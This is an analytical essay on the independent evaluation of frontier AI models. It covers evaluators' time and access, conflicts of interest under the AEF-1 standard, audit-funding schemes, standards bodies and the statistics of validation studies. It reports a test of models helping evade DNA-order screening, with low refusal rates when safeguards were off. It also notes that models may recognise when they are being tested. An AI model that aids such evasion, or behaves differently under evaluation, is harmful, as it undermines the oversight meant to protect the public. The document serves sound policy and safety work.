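Outside evaluators often have too little time to run their tests properly, let alone check them. SecureBio got only four business days for its assessment of Astra, even though it had narrowed the scope, while at least 20 are often necessary according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), two evaluators, including Britain's institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

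SecureBio had more time with the next model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and finished its report on 13 November, a span of 15 weekdays. One test asked the model to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. An early version refused only 2.1% of the time when the separate programs that block dangerous biology requests were switched off, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused every time. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

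SecureBio found the problem within five days, so a short test can catch a large change. The extra fortnight allowed it to test the repair before the model's release on 17 November. It would take far longer to find out whether the screening test predicts what a real criminal could do.

Access matters as much as time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which can make scores less noisy. White-box access is full access and lets them retrain the model, for example to find out whether it can still do tasks it refuses. Evaluators also need information, because an outsider who doesn't know what was in the training data will struggle to tell whether a model solved the developer's 100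 tasks or remembered them.

Giving outsiders more access to a model increases the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. They also want outsiders to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Validation needs this continued access because it often involves running a corrected test on old models.

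European Union law may partly settle how much access evaluators get, at least for evaluations by the European Commission. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. Draft rules published in 2026 would add model weights, the systems that run the model, and every level of access a provider gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

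### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets what it calls minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and anyone who owns shares in the company under test, or whose immediate family member does, should not take part in the evaluation. AEF-1 ends with a checklist of questions, based on these conditions, that evaluators answer publicly.

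These disclosures are useful even when they don't remove the conflict of interest. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products. METR says this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

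A reader who knows this can decide how far to trust METR's report, but must guess how much the ties mattered. Disclosure also doesn't remove the dependence, because an evaluator that needs access to a company's next unreleased model still has to stay on good terms with that company.

### Criticism of AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two essays in late 2026 disputing the Forum's claims to independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money and staff among the Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole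 network and suggests that readers imagine the AI companies were oil companies.

People involved with the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines its text and finds several gaps:

- **Jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. It misses someone who left last month or has a job offer pending. Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past, and one leading journal covers the previous 48 months.
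- **Competitors.** The standard bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a rival's stake.
- **Family and friends.** Shares held by a spouse count as a conflict, but the checklist has no question that would catch shares held by a sister.
- **Future access.** Nothing in the standard stops a developer from rewarding a mild report with an invitation to test the next model.
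- **Donors.** The people who fund an evaluator can own undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives two real cases of the gap in the disclosure of job ties. During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

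The second essay appeared on 3 December 2026, so there has been little time for a detailed reply, but some points already favour the evaluators. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks comes from METR's own report, so METR apparently disclosed more than the checklist's question required. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people who have it will probably have had contact with the companies. The Forum says that far more work is needed on the conditions for credible evaluations.

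The ties that Bak-Coleman describes show a risk of bias, but the essays don't try to show that any particular finding was wrong. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. An evaluator hoping for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, but many of the charities fund this work because they fear catastrophic risks from AI, which could push evaluators towards false alarms.

Several of the gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years instead of the present, include pending offers, and ask the same questions about rivals as about the developer under test. Future access is a harder problem because developers choose who tests their next models, and no disclosure form can change that.

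### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the leading developers began to offer some outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

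On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, signed by more than 100 people, on how companies should embed outside evaluators. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with no other significant commercial business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings with only narrow and temporary redactions. They should be protected from retaliation, including by funding that continues after an unflattering report. They should also have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

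Accenture's other work for Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on independence. A later agreement between Anthropic and METR comes closer to the letter's terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

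METR is so far the only evaluator with this status. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so a reader who sees only favourable reviews from that tier can't know whether there were unfavourable ones. In November, OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had invested in Goodfire the year before, though nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

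Kalkar and colleagues worry that these arrangements will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. The companies chose the evaluators, wrote the tiers and can presumably decline to renew an agreement. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the access leads to useful results.

Validation would be one good use for it. An evaluator inside the company in our example could follow the model as it works on the company's own software and compare its record there with its score of 43. An outsider with only a programming interface could not collect this evidence about real engineering work. The comparison would take months, though, and the evaluator would have to resist pressure to spend all of that time on the next release.

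### When someone else pays the auditor

The most direct evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

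For the other plants, the researchers changed several things together. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technical staff to remeasure the pollution at a random sample of plants. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the technical staff.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

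This is strong evidence that auditors skew their results in favor of the client who hires them, and that they can stop when the arrangement changes. A developer's critics would fear a similar pattern in AI evaluations, with scores reported just below a threshold of 50. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. An AI scheme that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

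There were hundreds of plants in Gujarat, so an auditor who annoyed one could easily work at others. In AI, there are only a handful of leading developers and perhaps a few evaluators able to do a given test, so random assignment would keep bringing the same organisations together, and they would still have reasons to stay on good terms.

The largest difference between Gujarat's audits and AI evaluations is that everyone in Gujarat agreed on how to measure particles in a chimney, so a repeat measurement could expose a false report. If a second evaluator reran an AI developer's 100 tasks, that would expose someone who had reported a score of 52 as 49, but it wouldn't show whether the tasks were badly chosen. Reforms like Gujarat's can make evaluators report their results honestly, but someone still has to check whether the test is valid.

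### Funds that choose the evaluator

Several proposals, responding to failures in finance, would have developers pay for outside evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could go to a more generous agency if they disliked the rating. As Scholl emphasises in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the agencies had government approval, and it didn't help. Lenient agencies won business immediately, while any penalty was years away and too small to threaten their survival. Scholl expects a market of AI auditors to favour speed and low cost in the same way.

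*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper puts that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each contribution would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors who work with a single company would rotate after a set period.

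The fund would stop developers from shopping for a lenient assessor. It would do less to stop a developer that disliked the results in general from withdrawing its money, because contributions would be voluntary, at least at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally, but the proposal has a similar weakness. The industry fee that pays for the clearinghouse would be opt-in, and developers with the most to hide would have little reason to join.

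Kalkar and colleagues would require companies by law to pay in advance. They point to the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, which collects mandatory fees from those companies, and to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has charged drug companies fees for reviews since 1992. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, is funded through a legally separate trust that Meta created with $130 million, but the board still depends on Meta to add money. A compulsory levy removes that dependence, though legislators would have to pass it over the objections of companies that prefer to choose their own evaluators.

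Their fund would have five accounts:

1. Core verification, which pays evaluators for ordinary assessments.
2. A protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.
3. Shared methods and new entrants, with grants for reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' competence.
4. Public reporting of combined findings.
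5. Administration and oversight.

An allocation committee would choose evaluators from competing bids, comparing prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. This is a reasonable answer to Scholl's worry about cheap audits. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick the replacement.

Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages and following an approved plan, whatever they found. That protects them from pressure, but it rewards following the procedure rather than getting the right answer. The auditors in Gujarat were also checked through repeat measurements, and later earned more for accuracy. The reserve account could pay for similar checks on a random sample of AI evaluations, unless incidents used up the money first.

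Validation studies have no separate account. They would fit best under shared methods, where they would compete with training and competence tests. Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest how to divide the money. Ordinary assessments have deadlines and a company waiting for the result, so they could easily take money from less urgent validation studies. Reserving a fixed share would prevent this. Even 5% of a $50 million fund would be $2.5 million a year, enough for hundreds of checks like the $8,550 review of the developer's failed submissions, or for one or two serious studies of whether test scores predict real work.

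The Health Effects Institute, one of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues list, already funds this kind of shared research. It studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and committees independent of both evaluate its projects. A similar committee for AI could choose which tests to study by how many decisions depend on them, and publish the results even when a widely used test turns out to be poor.

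## What a standards body would do and which duties it should keep apart

A fund can pay for validation studies, but somebody still has to judge the results and stop evaluators from using methods that fail. This is work for a standards body, an organisation that writes, maintains or approves requirements for evaluations and evaluators. Organisations called standards bodies have quite different duties, some of which conflict.

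### Six duties

If a standards body took over the developer's test of 100 software-engineering tasks, it or its partners would have six things to do:

- **Write requirements.** Evaluators might have to allow eight hours per task and have engineers read every failed submission.
- **Run validation studies.** These would show whether a score obtained in this way supports a claim about engineering skill.
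- **Test evaluators' proficiency.** The body would give evaluators work with known answers and see how they do.
- **Accredit evaluators.** It would formally recognise an organisation as competent to do a stated kind of work, and withdraw the recognition if the work was poor.
- **Assign work.** It would choose who tests the developer's next model.
- **Settle disputes.** It might have to decide whether the developer must show an evaluator its training records.

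Two international standards already cover some of this work for laboratories in general. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for testing laboratories, which must validate any method they developed themselves or use outside its intended scope. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests. Kalkar and colleagues want ISO/IEC 17043 to apply to tests of AI evaluators, and they suggest hiding some test cases in evaluators' ordinary work. For example, a provider could add 20 old submissions with known verdicts to an evaluator's queue and count how many the evaluator gets right.

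When nobody knows the right answer, providers often compare each laboratory with the group. If *x* is a laboratory's result, *m* the group's average and *σ* the spread the provider considers acceptable, the laboratory's score is

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*σ*

and a *z* beyond 3 in either direction usually calls for action. Suppose the group averages 44 on the developer's tasks, *σ* is 3, and one laboratory reports 58. Its *z* is 4.7, so it looks incompetent, although it may be the only one that found a good prompt. Known answers are therefore much better where they exist.

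### How Kalkar and colleagues divide the work

Kalkar and colleagues start from four principles. An evaluator's findings are evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. The people who set rules don't apply them, the people who apply rules don't police themselves, and the people who pay for evaluations don't control them. This gives each duty a different home:

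| Duty | Who would do it | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | Lawmakers decide which uses need an evaluation; standards-setting bodies write the criteria | Neither conducts evaluations |
| Run validation studies | Validation institutions, such as universities and measurement institutes | Evaluators must still justify the methods they choose |
| Test proficiency | Certification bodies, which certify individual evaluators | Another body accredits the certifiers |
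| Accredit evaluators | A designation and oversight body | It conducts no evaluations |
| Assign work | A fund administrator, with an independent committee | It has no role in accreditation and sees no findings |
| Settle disputes | An arbitration authority for access; a panel of other evaluators for findings | Panel members took no part in the original evaluation |

Under this scheme, if the developer refused to give its evaluator some records, the developer would have to propose an alternative, and the arbitration authority would make a binding decision. The developer could dispute the findings, or fix the problem and ask for a retest. The oversight body might later pick this evaluation for a quality check. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

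Accreditation would cover only a stated category of work, so an organisation approved to assess classroom tutors could not also test hacking ability. At first the oversight body would mainly check expertise and quality management, which it can already assess. It would require validated methods as they become available, and until then evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. The staging is sensible, but it means the first evaluators would be accredited before anyone had checked their methods. The disclosure needs to be prominent, or the public will take accreditation as proof that the tests work.

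### What goes wrong when one body does everything

A single agency with all six duties would have conflicts of interest. Suppose it wrote a rule allowing models one hour per task, and its own researchers later found that they need eight. Publishing that finding would cast doubt on every verdict the agency had approved under the rule, so its managers would have a reason to delay by asking for another study. If accreditation fees paid its salaries, the agency would lose income whenever it removed an evaluator. A developer that thought its evaluator was unqualified would have to complain to the agency that accredited and assigned that evaluator.

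The scheme avoids most of these conflicts but still leaves room for some. The fund administrator would have separate governance but sit inside the oversight body. A standards-setting body could also serve as a validation institution, which would let it test its own rules. The fund administrator would choose both the original evaluator and the panel that reviews disputed findings, so it might prefer reviewers who would vindicate its first choice. The panel's members would also compete with the original evaluator for work.

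Separating duties can also keep information from the people who need it. Kalkar and colleagues would give standards-setting bodies and validation institutions only anonymous, combined findings. A validator might learn from these that faulty checks were common, but it could not find the faults itself. Validators also need the tasks and the failed submissions, under the same confidentiality rules as evaluators.

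Single agencies have also done well in other fields. Weidinger and colleagues say central organisation made possible the "Poison Squad" experiments, in which the American chemist Harvey Wiley's team spent years studying the effects of chemicals on volunteers. The US road-safety agency writes standards for cars, tests them and enforces the rules, and its work had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles by the early 1980s. But outsiders can use road deaths to check independently whether that agency's standards work. There is no such record for the severe harms that AI thresholds are meant to prevent, so a mistaken standard could last much longer.

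### What separation costs

Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate the cost of having so many bodies, but we can calculate it roughly. If five bodies each needed ten staff at $200,000 a year, they would spend $10 million a year on staff before testing any models. One agency that shared its managers, lawyers and security staff might need 35 people, at $7 million a year. The extra $3 million is small compared with the $10 million to $50 million that one funding proposal would collect from each leading company.

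Delay is a more serious problem. If bidding takes two weeks, plan approval one week, testing four weeks, and the developer's response and retest two weeks, the process takes nine weeks, slightly longer than the usual gap between a leading developer's releases. The committee could save time by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year, and the oversight body could approve standard plans in advance, but disputes would still add weeks.

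The shortage of experts may be the biggest limit on separating these duties. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so many of the same people would write the rules, sit on the panels and run the tests. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff already share social networks and ideas about risk. Dividing the duties among five legal entities would therefore provide less independence than it appeared to if they all hired from the same social circle.

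It therefore makes sense to separate duties where combining them could hide a mistake. The body that writes a method should not decide whether it is valid. An accreditor should not compete with the evaluators it accredits, and whoever assigns an evaluator should not choose who hears an appeal against its findings. Validation studies and proficiency tests could share an organisation, because both need tasks with known answers and statisticians with the same skills.

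### How other fields validate methods

Forensic science is an example of late validation. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences found that many forensic disciplines lacked a solid foundation in research, though courts had relied on them for decades. NIST now carries out "scientific foundation reviews" of these methods. According to NIST, reviewers identify the science behind a method, then assess the evidence for its reliability, its limits, and the gaps in what is known. NIST released a draft of the review procedure for comment in September 2018 and published the final version in 2020, 11 years after the Academy's finding.

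A review can assess only public evidence. According to HSToday, NIST's draft review of methods for analyzing DNA mixtures (samples containing DNA from two or more people) found too little public data to assess independently how reliable the methods are. A reviewer of AI evaluations would have the same problem with developers' private tests.

Drug manufacturers validate their own laboratory procedures, and the regulator reviews the data. They must show that a procedure detects the right substance and not an impurity, gives correct results on samples of known content, and gives similar results when repeated. They also state the range of concentrations over which this holds. One common design takes three measurements at each of three concentrations. The equivalent for the developer's automatic checks would be submissions that engineers had already judged, from clearly broken to excellent.

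Nuclear engineers check a computer model of a reactor accident by comparing its predictions with experiments, often on smaller equipment that reproduces part of the accident. They can't cause an accident in a working reactor to test the model. In the United States, the company seeking a licence supplies the comparisons and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines them. This is the closest parallel to validating a danger threshold, since AI evaluators can't wait for a disaster either. Hacking challenges could serve as their experiments.

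Toxicologists use several laboratories when they validate a replacement for an animal test. In Europe, a reference laboratory of the European Commission coordinates much of this work. The laboratories follow the same written protocol and receive chemicals under code, so they don't know which are harmful. The organisers measure how well results agree within and between laboratories, and how often they match what is already known about each chemical. Independent scientists then review the study, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, may adopt the test as an international guideline. European advisers endorsed the first skin irritation test on laboratory-grown human skin in 2007, after the laboratory work had finished, but the OECD didn't adopt a guideline until 2010.

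### What the joint testing exercises found

Government AI institutes have run several joint exercises that resemble the toxicologists' studies in some respects. The institutes' main aim was to learn how to test models rather than to rate particular ones.

The first took place in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their first results on a set of school mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points. After sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the gap to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, which put all three within two points. On a reading test, scores ranged from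 73.3 to 82.7. The American institute, which had put more work into its prompts, recorded the highest score.

The closest thing to a real interlaboratory study is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three models on 12 office and customer-service scenarios to see whether agents would leak sensitive information while doing ordinary work. Both institutes used the same scenarios, scoring criteria and language model as judge, with ten runs per scenario, but each built its own software. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything both correctly and safely.

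| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five points, and the other is 23 points apart. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about 1% of single comparisons, and at least once in six comparisons about 6% of the time. The gap is therefore probably real, but the two set-ups differed in too many ways to say what caused it. For example, Korea's agents had to call a tool to speak to the simulated customer, while Singapore's took turns with it.

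Some of the smaller gaps arose because Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs on Korea's scenarios. Those runs had hit a limit on the number of steps, while no Korean run hit a limit. If those 17 count as failures, Singapore's results become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two percentage points of Korea's. A shared protocol should specify how to treat unfinished runs.

Scoring was a larger problem in an earlier exercise on agents, which covered nine languages and is described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The two language models used as judges disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Baek and colleagues replaced general verdicts with five to 15 specific yes-or-no questions per task, such as whether an email disclosed an API key, which is a kind of password for software. When people checked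 a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the questions in Korea's sample and 99.3% in Singapore's. The two exercises also used different models and tasks, so the specific questions may not fully explain the higher agreement.

Human graders are fallible too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that graders in a test of safeguards in ten languages sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The results came from a single run per language, after a few trial repeats had looked consistent enough.

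In the cybersecurity part of the exercise on agents, models attempted each task ten times. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, the two models each had mixed results on about half, so a single run would not have reliably shown whether a model could do a particular task. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Between 13% and 40% of failed attempts, depending on the model, showed signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files.

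The institutes in that part agreed on a common baseline, and then each varied different settings. This was efficient, but it doesn't show how much their results would differ under the same settings. The report also has a slip that a separate reviewer might have caught. In the analysis, more random output hurts Model E and has no effect on Model F, but the list of key findings swaps the two models.

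### An interlaboratory study of the developer's 100 tasks

With these lessons, a validation institution could design a study to find out how much the developer's score depends on who runs the test.

1. **Fix the model.** Every laboratory has to test the same version. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for grading AI agents, warns that a provider may change or retire a model behind an unchanged name, after which nobody may be able to repeat its behaviour. The developer should promise in writing to keep one version running until the study ends.
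2. **Write the protocol.** It specifies the tools, the prompts, the time limit, the scoring, and the treatment of unfinished runs. The institution registers it before testing, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested after its first exercise.
3. **Recruit eight evaluators.** Each builds its own set-up from the written protocol. If they all copied one program, the study would mostly measure how well they copy.
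4. **Run a small trial.** The evaluators try a few spare tasks, clear up misunderstandings and then freeze the protocol.
5. **Collect the results.** Each evaluator runs all 100 tasks five times, which makes 4,000 attempts in total.
6. **Analyse them separately.** Statisticians who ran none of the tests compare the results. They read the logs of any unusual laboratory before deciding whether to exclude it.

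ISO 5725, the international standard for such studies, separates two kinds of spread. Let *s*ᵣ be the standard deviation between runs in one laboratory, *s*ₘ the standard deviation of the laboratories' averages, and *n* the number of runs in each. Part of the spread in the averages is only run-to-run noise, so the analysts subtract it to find the spread between laboratories, *s*_L:

*s*_L² = *s*ₘ² − *s*ᵣ²/*n*

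Suppose *s*ᵣ is 2 points and *s*ₘ is 5.08. Then *s*_L² is 25.8 − 0.8 = 25, and *s*_L is 5. A single run in a laboratory picked at random varies for both reasons, and its standard deviation is the reproducibility standard deviation:

*s*_R = √(*s*ᵣ² + *s*_L²) = √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.4

The difference between two such results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so in 95% of cases the results will be within 1.96 × √2 × 5.4, or about 15 points, of each other, even if the model has not changed. One laboratory could report 43 and another 57, on opposite sides of the threshold, with no real disagreement. Two runs in the same laboratory would usually be within 5.5 points of each other, so the developer would place far too much confidence in its own repeats.

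Extra laboratories are worth more than extra runs. With *k* laboratories and *n* runs in each, the standard error of the overall average is

√((*s*_L² + *s*ᵣ²/*n*)/*k*)

Twenty runs in one laboratory leave a standard error of 5.0 points, whereas five runs in each of four laboratories cut it to 2.5.

The estimate of the spread is uncertain. With eight laboratories, an observed *s*ₘ of 5.08 is compatible with a true value from about 3.4 to 10.3. With three, the range is about 2.6 to 32, so exercises with two or three institutes can find causes of disagreement but can't measure its usual size. Eight capable evaluators might be hard to find. If each attempt cost $10 and each laboratory needed 80 engineer hours at $150 an hour, the eight-laboratory study would cost $136,000.

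Errors that all the laboratories share would still go undetected, as would the effect of chance in choosing these 100 tasks. The institution should therefore check the scoring with submissions whose correct verdicts are known, and separately study whether the scores predict performance on real work.

### When models change faster than methods

One objection is that a standards body would be too slow, since a developer may release a dozen models in the two years that forensic scientists took to finalise a review procedure.

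Validation can apply to a method and a stated range of use, as it does for drug tests, so it doesn't have to start again with each model. A certificate for a developer's test might cover agents that work alone with specified tools for up to eight hours per task. It could expire after a year, or sooner if the tasks leak into training data or a new way of prompting raises scores by more than five points. The validated range needn't include every level of skill. If the only decision is whether a model scores above or below 50, the test has to be accurate near 50, and it matters little whether it can tell 85 from 95.

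How long a validation holds depends on which part of the method it covers. A corrected check that accepts one space or two should stay correct whichever model wrote the code. Findings about elicitation go out of date sooner. Seah and colleagues found that doubling a limit of 2.5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes, but they warned that stronger models might make better use of the extra room. A certificate based on that finding should expire when a clearly stronger model appears. Evidence that models behave normally during a test may go out of date soonest, since a new model may be better at recognising that it is being tested.

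Renewing a certificate can be much quicker than earning it. When toxicologists alter a validated test slightly, they can often test the new version on a short list of reference chemicals instead of repeating the full study. Evaluators could likewise keep 20 reference tasks and have engineers grade a new model's submissions for those tasks by hand. If the engineers and the automatic checks disagreed much more often than before, the certificate would lapse until someone found out why.

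Expiry dates for evaluation methods only work if somebody is willing to enforce them. Developers like to compare new scores with old ones, and the people who wrote a method will usually think it can be used for another year. Kalkar and colleagues want a process for revising or retiring methods when new evidence shows that they missed some behaviour, even if the AI system itself hasn't changed, but they don't specify how often to review them. The organisation that decides whether to revise or retire a method should be separate from the one that wrote it.

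When a certificate expires before a replacement is ready, the evaluator should report that no validated method covers the model. The developer should treat this like any other verdict of "insufficient evidence", by keeping the extra safeguards in place.

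## Who could run a standards body and with what authority

To let a certificate expire over a developer's objections, an organisation needs people who understand the test, enough independence to resist the developer, and the power to enforce its decision. No existing organisation has all three, though an evaluators' association, an industry body, international standards committees and government institutes each have some. In 2024 researchers proposed another candidate, a taskforce within the European Union's AI institutions. This table gives a rough judgment of each.

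| Body | Technical expertise | Independence from developers | Speed | Legal force | International reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' association (AI Evaluator Forum) | High, since members run the tests | Moderate, since members need developers' permission to test unreleased models | Fast | None | Evaluators anywhere can adopt its standards |
| Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | High, since members build the models | Low | Fast | None | Members sell their models worldwide |
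| Formal standards committees (ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC) | Broad, across many industries | Mixed, since companies' staff take part | Slow, often about three years | Potentially strong, if a law relies on the standard | Very wide |
| Government institutes and their network | High | Fairly high, but access to models is mostly voluntary | Moderate | None so far in most countries | Ten members |
| Regulator's taskforce (proposed for the EU) | Depends on whom it can hire | High, if it excludes industry | Yearly updates planned | Strong, through the AI Act | The EU, and perhaps beyond |

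### Evaluators and developers as rule-makers

The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members do the work that a standards body would regulate, so they know what goes wrong in practice. The Forum can also act quickly. Within days of Anthropic's first partnership with evaluators embedded in the company, it published its conditions for such evaluators.

The group behind AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, can't make developers comply with it, as SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra showed. The standard also doesn't establish whether evaluators' tests are valid. The group's members write rules for themselves, so they have little reason to adopt inconvenient ones, such as a ban on assessing a recent employer.

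Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its positions reflect a consensus among its member firms. Its report on third-party assessments describes what members do or are considering, but sets no requirements. Outside assessors might check a developer's tests, run different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks.

The methodology review, one of the checks in the report, comes close to validation. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether a hacking exercise tests real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving, and whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. The report also suggests repeating tests whose results fall near a threshold, such as a score of 43 against 50. But the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look. A body that works by consensus among developers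 is also unlikely to adopt a rule that would stop one of them from releasing a model.

### Formal standards committees

The members of ISO and IEC, which publish the standards for testing laboratories, are national standards bodies. These bodies send experts from companies, universities and governments to write a standard, and the bodies then vote on it. A draft ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the countries taking part in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years, during which a leading developer might release 18 models.

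Kalkar and colleagues list ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, among the existing standards that an overseer of evaluators could use. It sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. A developer could have excellent procedures and still evaluate its model on 100 badly chosen tasks.

NIST is preparing a first draft of a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and collecting comments on it, to give the committees a head start. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) draws on its member firms' expertise and consensus. Companies can therefore influence the text before it reaches a committee and again through the experts who sit on that committee. A nonprofit evaluator with a small staff may be unable to spare anyone for three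 years of meetings.

Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, work in a similar way, but some of their standards have more legal force. These are "harmonised" standards, which the EU has requested and officially listed. If a developer follows one, regulators presume under the AI Act that the developer meets the legal obligations the standard covers. If such a standard allowed models one hour per task when they need eight, a developer could follow it, get a misleading score and still have a strong legal defence.

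Formal committees work well for rules that change slowly, such as how to report uncertainty or run a proficiency test, but they are too slow to decide how much computing power a new model should get.

### Government institutes

The American and British institutes employ their own evaluators and don't rely on developers for income. They can also get help from security agencies, as Britain's institute did when it designed its hardest cyber range. Their international network has produced guidance and joint tests, but it works by agreement and can't bind its members or developers. When members disagree on a question, as they did on several in February 2026, the network can only list it as open.

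Developers give the institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily and could withdraw it. The institutes also depend on governments, which can change priorities or cut the institutes' budgets. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate whatever body oversees evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps.

### The taskforce proposed for the EU

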